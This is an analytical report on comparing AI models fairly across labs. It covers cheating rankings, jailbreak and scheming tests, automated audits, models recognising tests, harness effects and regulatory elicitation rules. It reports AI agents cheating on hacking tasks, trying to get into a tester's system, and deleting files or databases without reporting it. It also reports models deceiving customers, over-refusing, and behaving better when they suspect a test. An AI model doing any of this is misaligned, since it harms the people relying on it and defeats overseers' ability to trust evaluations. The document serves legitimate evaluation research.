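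The scheming test had the same bias, since the testers had developed its first version against OpenAI's o3-mini, but the result was different. The test had 13 multi-step tasks, such as an impossible programming job that the model could falsely report as finished. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models on average. If the scenarios were harder on OpenAI's models, a tie suggests that those models were slightly less prone to scheming. The averages are fragile, though, because a few tasks with very high scheming rates can dominate them.

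Grading errors also affected the jailbreak test. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, and a program scored the models' answers. In one case, a landlord who disliked families and disabled people asked how to turn them away without breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria to apply to every applicant, such as credit history. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common with Claude. OpenAI checked many of them by hand and concluded that they explained most of Claude's apparent deficit against o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker even after allowing for these errors.

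Identical treatment could also put a model at a disadvantage. OpenAI's models accept a developer message, an extra layer of instructions from whoever builds the product. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutoring test and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent. The published ranking therefore understates how well OpenAI's models would do in a product that uses developer messages.

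On the factual questions, which model did better depended on the measure. Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of them, so it rarely said anything false. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. On one of the two question sets, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. A lab could truthfully claim that Claude makes fewer errors, that o3 gives more correct answers, or that on that question set they are about equally accurate when they answer.

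Anthropic's half of the exchange used long simulated conversations to test for cooperation with misuse, flattery of the user, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* adds that o3 was less open to misuse than any other model tested, including the Claude models, but refused too many requests.

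Each company published results in which the other's model did better, which is evidence against the suspicion that labs' in-house tests always favor their own models. Each also found the other's models too ready to refuse. This may be because a lab trains its models to refuse where it thinks they should, then writes tests based on the same judgement. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

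### Two rankings of cheating

By 2026, outside organisations had begun to publish their own comparisons. AISI measured how often five models cheated on its hacking exercises, and Gray Swan ranked 20 models on ordinary work.

| | AISI, July 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system | 25 scenarios in 11 working environments |
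| What counts as cheating | Leaving the task's scope or breaking its stated rules to take a shortcut | Tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary |
| Lowest rate | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% |
| Highest rate | GPT-5.4, 14.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the other three AISI rates as 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs. If those runs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 17%, which includes the rates for both other OpenAI models. Mythos Preview's rate is probably lower than GPT-5.4's, but the order of the models in between is uncertain.

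AISI used a language model to read each run and detect cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. The monitor may also miss more cases with some models than with others. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating. If the monitor finds cheating more easily when it can read a model's plans, these three models' rates are too low compared with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview.

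Asking the models did not help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be confusion about the limits of a hacking exercise, and AISI says its label does not necessarily imply intent to deceive.

Differences in ability can also affect how often models cheat on the same exercise. A model that can find the hidden string honestly has little reason to cheat, while a weaker one may get stuck and look for a shortcut. In an extreme case, AISI set up an exercise wrongly, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside server to try to get into AISI's testing system. Ability doesn't explain the whole ranking, however, because AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. It attributes much of the variation to how each developer trains its models.

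In one task in Gray Swan's test, an agent had to free up storage shared with other teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's models took the first four places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%.

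Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each model's cheating rate as the mean over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 differ by 3.3 points, less than a single scenario can contribute, so adding or dropping one could close the gap. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. One or two scenarios could not explain the much larger gap between these models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

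The two rankings order the leading companies differently. Both of Anthropic's models cheated less than all three of OpenAI's in AISI's test, but OpenAI's best models cheated less than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's. The models Faisal lists are all newer than AISI's five, so OpenAI may have improved faster in the intervening months. The tasks also differ, and a model could respect a colleague's files but break the rules of a hacking game. Somebody would have to run the same models through both tests to separate these explanations.

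AISI's ranking fits better with METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model in the same harness. AISI ranked it second of five for cheating, within the margin of error of first. The two testers used different tasks, and both found that the model cheats a lot.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

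*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds deliberate loopholes to command-line tasks and uses a program to record whenever an agent exploits one, so no human or language model has to judge the agent's behaviour. This removes the risk that a judge is stricter with one model than another. However, the measured rate of cheating covers only the planted loopholes, so a model that prefers some other way of cheating would appear better behaved than it is.

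### Audits that one lab's model runs

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program in which one model, the auditor, invents situations, plays the user and supplies fake tools, while another model grades the conversation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a second version from January 2026, with 70 new scenarios and results for newer models from several developers.

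Early in 2026 an outside researcher used Petri to test several companies' models against Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The researcher split the constitution into 205 rules and had Claude Opus 4.5 try to make each model break them, in conversations of up to 30 turns. Claude then reviewed the suspected breaches. The researcher did the same with OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec.

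| Model | Rules of Anthropic's constitution broken | Rules of OpenAI's Model Spec broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 2.5% |

Each model broke fewer of its own developer's rules than the other model did. On Anthropic's constitution, Sonnet 4.6 broke about four rules and GPT-5.2 broke 31, too large a difference to be chance. Some of the breaches reflect disagreement about what good behaviour is. For example, Sonnet 4.6 revealed a developer's private instructions when a user asked about them directly. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids this, but the researcher read Anthropic's constitution as favouring it. Three of Sonnet's eleven breaches of the Model Spec were disagreements of this kind. Without them, Sonnet had eight breaches and GPT-5.2 had about five, a difference that could easily be chance.

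Some breaches are more than differences of opinion. Few people, under any rulebook, would defend GPT-5.2 for following an operator's instructions to deceive customers about a known product defect. Claude models also had serious failures. Opus 4.6, acting as a network monitor, mistook a routine nightly backup for an attack and cut off 2,400 clients after trying for about three minutes to reach a human.

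Claude wrote the scenarios, reviewed the breaches and was one of the models tested. A judge from the same family may read the constitution the way Claude models do and treat a rival's reasonable interpretation as a breach. The older Claude Sonnet 4 broke 15.0% of the rules, as many as GPT-5.2 did, which is some evidence against a simple bias towards Claude. But the judge could still be biased towards recent Claude models, which probably resemble it more closely. Another company's model could review the same conversations to check for bias.

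The table's two columns aren't directly comparable either, because the researcher saved money by using a weaker auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for OpenAI's document. A weaker auditor may find fewer breaches, so part of the difference between GPT-5.2's two rates, 15.0% and 2.5%, may come from the change of auditor. Comparing two models within one column avoids this problem.

The results also depended on the model's settings. GPT-5.2 broke 2.5% of OpenAI's rules in its standard version, 3.6% with medium reasoning effort and 7.1% with low effort. A tester who ran it at low effort would have found that it broke more of OpenAI's rules than Sonnet 4.6 did.

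A long automated audit and a lab's own tests can each miss failures that the other finds. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reported that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests, but the audit got it to write about 600 lines of code for attacking industrial equipment, under the pretext of training security staff. For Opus 4.6, the audit found no breach of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic's system card described a case in which the model recognised that it was being asked about fentanyl and still gave detailed guidance on making it.

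### Training against the test

Some of a model's good results may come from training on similar tests. If a lab finds that its model lies in a certain kind of simulated office, it will train the next version not to. That training may make the model more honest everywhere, or it may mainly teach it how to act in simulated offices. The model would score equally well on the lab's own test in either case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report.

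A lab can train its own models against its private tests, but not a rival's. If it publishes a ranking based on those tests, its own model has in effect been trained against earlier versions of them, while the rival's model is being tested on them for the first time. The two-way exchange in 2025 partly offset this advantage because each company's models faced an unfamiliar set of tests.

A reader of the constitution audit raised this objection, noting that Anthropic had used automated methods much like Petri while developing its recent models. The researcher had asked someone on the relevant team at Anthropic, who thought the two methods differed enough for the results to be interesting. This is somewhat reassuring, but the opinion comes from the company whose models did best in the audit.

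The same question applies to the permissions test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, where the rate fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for the new model. If OpenAI wrote the test after seeing how GPT-5.6 Sol failed, that model was bound to do badly on it. If OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on similar situations, a score of zero is weak evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar ones. A fall that large is unlikely to be only an artefact, and results on Gray Swan's private scenarios offer some independent support, since a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of all. But those results come from a different model and a different kind of test, so they cannot confirm the size of the improvement.

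### Noticing the test

Models also differ in how often they recognise a test. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises that it is being tested, *u* its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't, and *w* its rate when it does. The tester measures

(1 − *a*) × *u* + *a* × *w*.

Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the first recognises 20% of the tests and the second 60%, their measured rates will be 8% and 4%. The second model appears to misbehave half as often, but both would misbehave 10% of the time in real use, where neither has reason to suspect a test.

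In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI found that reasoning models from both companies remarked that they might be in a test. When given an impossible programming task, o3 wrote that the task was probably a trap and that it should report the problem and not cheat. Opus 4 wrote that it might be in a test of its decision-making under pressure. OpenAI gave examples but did not report how often each model made such remarks, so readers cannot correct its scheming results for any difference between the models.

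A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. When the researcher who ran the constitution audit tested GPT-5 against OpenAI's rules, GPT-5 was told that it was working in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. It deleted a customer database and emailed 523 employees that they had been dismissed. Under OpenAI's rules, models should assume that their actions have real effects even if they are probably in a test. A model that thinks a situation is a harmless exercise may behave worse than it would in real use, in which case *w* is larger than *u* and the test exaggerates the danger.

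Testers could discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Discarding them would also treat models unequally, because a model that reasons at length would lose more runs than one that writes little reasoning, as Opus 4.7 often did when it cheated in AISI's exercises.

Another approach is to make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic revised Petri to do this in January 2026, and in March its researchers published a measure of how easily one can tell Petri's conversations from real ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suggest adding evidence from real conversations, because written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to spot. But with real conversations, the scenarios may again be unequal. People may use one company's model mostly for programming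 and another's mostly for advice, so a difference in misbehaviour could come from the users. A tester could give both models conversations from one product, but one of the two models would have written all the earlier replies.

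## Equal settings, equal budgets, or each model at its best

Treating two models identically can put one at a disadvantage, as it did when OpenAI tested its own models without the developer message to match Claude. Anyone who asks labs for fair comparisons therefore has to specify what testers should keep equal, such as the settings, the budget, or the work of tuning each model. Testers could instead try to get the best out of each model, using whatever methods that model needs.

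### What each kind of equality can support

With identical settings, every model gets the same prompts, harness, tools and number of attempts. This suits a claim that one model is safer than another in a particular product, because a company that swaps the models will probably leave the rest of the product unchanged. It also suits many claims about behaviour, because misbehaviour rates are comparable only when the models face the same situations. Results from identical settings are weaker evidence about capability, because a poor shared set-up can reverse a ranking, as Meta's bare prompt did with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

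With an equal budget, each model may use the same amount of tokens, money or time, but testers can choose different prompts and harnesses. This suits claims about what someone with limited resources could do, such as a claim that a new model adds little to what an attacker could already get for the same money. Testers have to choose the unit carefully, because equal numbers of tokens can cost different amounts. CAISI (2026) lists the prices of two models of similar ability, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model costs more per million tokens of new input ($1.74, compared with $0.75) but less per million tokens of output ($3.48, compared with $4.50).

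Equal tuning effort means testers put the same amount of work into adapting the prompts and harness to each model, for instance two weeks or fifty tries per model. This removes the unfair advantage a model gains when testers spend longer tuning for it. It is the natural standard for claims that one model is harder to attack than another, where it means giving equally skilled attackers the same time to develop attacks against each model. Equal effort can still leave unequal elicitation gaps.

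Finally, testers can try to measure each model at its strongest credible performance, using a different harness, budget and amount of work for each. "Credible" rules out scores that a model got by cheating, and scores that took more effort than any realistic user or attacker could match. The other approaches rely on the two models' elicitation gaps being about the same size, whereas here testers try to make both gaps small. A lab needs this approach to claim that a model is below a fixed danger threshold, and it is also the best basis for claiming that one model is less capable of harm than another. But it takes the most work, and testers can never be sure they have reached a model's strongest performance.

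### One pair of models, several answers

Suppose the developer of model A wants to claim that the model is worse at hacking than model B. Testers run both models in the same harness and record the percentage of tasks each solves.

| Tokens allowed per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 30 |
| 10 million | 34 | 40 |
| 100 million | 52 | 44 |

Model A is 10 points behind at the smallest budget and 8 points ahead at the largest. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget between these points, the models score equally at about 27 million tokens. Every row compares the models with identical settings and equal token budgets. The developer could still publish only the 10-million-token row, describe the test accurately, and mislead readers about which model is more dangerous when used by someone with a larger budget.

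The answer changes again if the models get equal money or equal tuning effort. If A's tokens cost ten times as much as B's, an attacker can buy 10 million of A's or 100 million of B's for the same money, and B leads by 44 to 34. Suppose also that the testers spent two weeks building the shared harness around A. If two weeks of similar work on a harness for B raised its score at 100 million tokens to 55, B would lead by 55 to 52 with equal tuning effort. These scores may not be either model's best. In the shared harness, A gained 18 points from the last tenfold increase in budget and B gained only 4, so A might lead again with a billion tokens.

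A's developer could truthfully claim that A solves fewer tasks than B in the shared harness when users are limited to 10 million tokens per task. It could not safely conclude that A is less capable of harm if realistic attackers can use 100 million. Small budgets are especially misleading when A is the newer model, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

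In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI divides claims into three kinds and recommends a harness and a set of evidence for each.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: a system can do a certain kind of task when testers try to draw out its best performance | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | Harness, tools, elicitation advice, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up is a good stand-in for the claimed capability |
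| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another in a shared set-up | One shared harness, or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, token efficiency or cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: a system's safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack | Whatever supports the strongest credible attack by the relevant attacker | The behaviour tested, the safeguards in place, the attack strategy, its harness, and the budget or effort allowed |

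Strong elicitation means measuring a model at its strongest credible performance. A controlled comparison gives every model the same settings and budget, although testing each model on a fixed set of harnesses makes it more likely that one will suit it. For safeguards, OpenAI warns that too weak an attack can hide a danger and too large a budget can exaggerate one.

A claim that a lab's model is less capable of harm than a rival's combines the first two kinds, because it compares two models but depends on strong elicitation of both. OpenAI allows testers to compare systems in different optimised set-ups if they label the result as a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison. It says a custom harness for every task and system would be ideal for drawing out the most capability, but is impractical for now. Its list of evidence for controlled comparisons doesn't include how much work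 testers put into adapting the set-up to each model, so a report could follow the list without disclosing that one model was tuned more than another.

OpenAI suggests using its own open-source harness, Codex, as the shared harness for comparing coding agents. OpenAI has an interest in that choice, since METR describes Codex and Anthropic's rival product, Claude Code, as explicitly optimised for their own companies' models. If every lab's model ran in Codex, the settings would be identical, but OpenAI's models might have the smallest elicitation gap. They would then look better at programming and more dangerous on a hacking test, relative to other labs' models. Because the code is public, rivals can at least inspect it and point out features that put their models at a disadvantage. Testers could also run every model in both products.

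### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 with US models

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best US models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own figures as showing a lag of about two months, because they put V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

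CAISI mostly gave the models equal settings and budgets. On agent tasks, every model ran in ReAct, a simple harness in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. The limit was one million weighted tokens (some tokens count more than others) for hacking exercises and for PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. For SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs to fix, the limit was 500,000.

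CAISI also took some steps to get V4's best performance. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the system prompt and the maximum amount of reasoning. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

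σ(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ),

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *δ*ⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means that Opus had about three times V4's odds of solving a given task. Most of that difference came from three of the nine tests.

| CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
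|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Average of two science and three mathematics tests | 91% | 89% |

In a passage that is mainly Brand's view, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to the weight of these three tests. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking exercises and estimated the rest of the score statistically. PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and V4 took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so the three disputed tests would carry half the total weight of the nine it took.

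CAISI's design partly answers this objection. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick tests because V4 did badly on them. Private questions also protect against models that have trained on the answers, though outsiders cannot check them. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 applied to every model. Harder tests were bound to dominate the comparison, because strong models all score close to 100% in mathematics. The estimated hacking score remains a weak point, because it is the only hacking result that counts towards V4's overall position.

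Brand also objects that CAISI's simple agent holds models back. Brand wants each model to run in its preferred harness, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, with prompts written for that model. Brand cites the software tool Bun as evidence that PortBench understates what AI can do. Bun's developers moved it from one programming language to another by changing a million lines of code.

But DeepSeek's own coding scores also came from a simple harness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a harness with only a command line, a file-editing tool and a limit of 500 steps. V4 scored 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified with it, about 7 points more than CAISI measured. DeepSeek's table lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, only about 2 points above CAISI's figure. CAISI thinks its scores on this test are lower than other testers' because of differences in system prompts, harnesses and token budgets.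 If so, CAISI's settings may have lowered V4's score more than Opus's, and using the same settings for both models can hide that kind of error.

The evidence for that is limited. CAISI's score for V4 has a margin of nearly 3 points, and DeepSeek describes the coding harness only for its own models, so Opus's 80.8% may come from a different set-up. CAISI's check on GPQA-Diamond doesn't help, because answering science questions doesn't test whether an agent's tools work well. Reproducing DeepSeek's SWE-Bench score and then changing one part of the set-up at a time would have shown what caused the drop. A poor harness probably can't explain the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2 either, because CAISI lists no agent budget for that test.

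In July, CAISI moved further towards tailoring its test setup to each model. When it tested GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of the developer's scores and used the developer's prompt for mathematics. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

One million tokens is also a small budget for hacking, even allowing for the weighting, since AISI has found models that needed tens of millions. CAISI tested each model at only one budget, and the gap could be wider or narrower at another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) offers some evidence from a newer Chinese model. Models had up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished in six and seven. A clear gap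 therefore remained at a large budget, at least for Kimi K3.

The disagreement is also smaller than the contrast between eight months and two suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes DeepSeek's admission that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Lambert thinks the closed models' lead is larger than Brand does. CAISI's figure is at the high end of these estimates, and all of them put V4 behind. But a determined attacker might get more out of V4 than a lag measured with a simple agent and a small budget would suggest.

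### How much the harness changes the result

Brand assumes that models do better in the harnesses their developers built for them. METR had tested this in February 2026 by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared these with results from its own general harnesses, ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals to select the best one.

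METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR then raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the estimated horizon barely changed. Claude Code and Codex may have shown no improvement because they are designed for interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished a task by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

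METR acknowledges that its adaptations of the two products were rough and that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better, though it doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still matter to a lab whose model was just below a danger threshold. The choice between general harnesses also affected METR's preliminary measurements. Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so running both models in the same harness would have favoured one of them.

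Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger effects. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: ReAct, one with separate planning, acting and rating roles, and one that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, switching from ReAct to the three-role harness raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 56% to 84% but Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 69% to 75%. Gemini's 13-point lead over Claude therefore became a 9-point deficit. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the three harnesses.

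The reversal depends on how Starace counted failed runs. A software fault interrupted many of the Claude runs, and the figures for Opus leave those runs out. Counting them as wrong answers cuts Opus's gain from 28 points to 14 and leaves Gemini ahead in both harnesses. The ReAct version also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the harness's structure may not account for the whole gain. Starace switched off reasoning for every model, so the results are less relevant to models that reason at length before acting.

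For safety tests, the harness may matter less. Starace cites a study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations of six leading models, which found that the harness had only small effects on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same. Starace also cites Ndzomga's study of 33 harnesses, which found that changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the models' rank order stable.

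Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found less stable rankings in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, which uses public results for 18 models. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the harness changed, where 50% would mean the rankings were unrelated. The order largely held on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. They write in the main text that most benchmarks showed substantial reordering, but in an appendix that most pairs of harnesses preserved the ranking moderately well, so GAIA may be an unusually bad case. Cost varied even more than rank, and in the most extreme cases a specialised harness matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the price.

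Switching to a new harness can produce a large gain if the old one was poor, but may change little if the old one was already good. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, whereas METR found no clear benefit for Opus 4.5. The two studies used different tasks and compared against different harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised harnesses with one general harness in which the model must write Python code for every action, and they warn that their results depend on that choice. METR used general harnesses that already worked well for the models it tested.

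METR found that a simple harness of the same kind worked about as well as Claude Code for one of Anthropic's models, which somewhat weakens Brand's criticism of CAISI. But METR did not test DeepSeek V4, and Starace's results suggest that ReAct suits some models much better than others.

Gundlach and colleagues advise people who rank models to use the harness customers will use to predict ordinary performance, and to take each model's best result from several harnesses to measure its maximum capability. Taking the best result brings back the winner's curse, especially if testers try more harnesses on one model than on another. They can avoid this by choosing each model's harness on practice tasks and scoring the model on new ones.

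## Rules that would make elicitation symmetric

Several laws and standards already cover how thoroughly a lab should test its own model, but few cover how thoroughly it should test the model it compares against. A lab can therefore follow most of them and still publish an unfair comparison.

### Rules for testing a single model

The European Union has the most detailed elicitation rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is voluntary, but companies can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

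Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of the model deceiving its testers. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing and give the model the tools and harness it is likely to have when deployed. The company must give testers the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

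Everything on the list applies to one model at a time, so a lab could do all of it for its own model and then copy a rival's score from an advertisement. Under the reporting rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a company must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets at most a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results.

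The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked eight companies' published reports against these provisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba didn't mention any. Even the three that did are hard to compare, because OpenAI allowed 12 attempts for GPT-5 in its hacking tests and Google allowed between 10 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

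McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological danger. Under STREAM, a report must specify "the actions taken to surface the full range of model capabilities". To meet the minimum, the report must list the prompts, tools, harness and sampling method for each test. For full credit, it must also explain how the testers designed the prompts and give the limits on tokens or time. It should include results under other testing conditions, or say that none were tried. In the standard's invented example, a model scores 47.3% with ordinary settings and 63.7% with a better harness, a larger budget and the best of five tries. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a lab can get full credit for honestly describing a weak test.

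In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation for any test. Reed and colleagues also found that the format of one test may have hidden a difference between two models. OpenAI had reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that required the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Both models took the same version each time, but the easier version may have capped both scores. The three reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

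Safety claims are poorly documented outside the largest labs too. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from reports by the benchmark project HELM. Only 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported, compared with 38.1% of all claims.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that evaluation reports also describe the circumstances of the test, including who ran it, who paid for it, and what access, computing and time the testers had. They scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each item. On access and resources, where a reader would look for signs of unequal effort, seven reports gave minimal information and the other 13 gave none.

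AISI's elicitation checklist is meant to make experiments by its own teams comparable. AISI asks its researchers to fix glaring failures, run a pilot study, report failed experiments as well as successful ones, and keep going until they are "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance". The published summary doesn't cover how to divide effort between two developers' models.

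Companies' own safety frameworks are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover much besides elicitation. The frameworks' wording matters more here, because many use phrases such as "as appropriate" that let the company decide later what it will do.

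Vague wording also helps the company legally. California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A precise elicitation rule in the framework would make a violation easier to prove.

### Rules for comparing models

The European Commission's Code governs comparisons in two places. A company can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one of its own whose risks it has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before launch or have to give them free access afterwards.

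The company therefore benefits from a low score for the new model and a high score for the old one. The Code provides some protection, because its elicitation standard applies to these benchmark runs and the company must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. But the Code does not require similar elicitation effort on both models. A company that knows its old model much better than its new one could argue that both tests were state of the art, even if they underestimated the new model's capabilities by much more.

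The other comparison concerns theft. The Code waives its security duties for any model less capable than one anyone can already download. This makes sense, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the exemption doesn't specify how to measure the two models, so a lab that under-tests its own model could exempt it from those duties.

Government testing institutes have published more general advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It recommends that when models are compared, "evaluation of outputs should always be comparable", which means using the same graders and scoring criteria for every model. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because an unsuitable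 prompt "tells you little about what that model could do". It also advises testers to record every setting they tried or discarded, and to use separate questions for tuning and for the final score.

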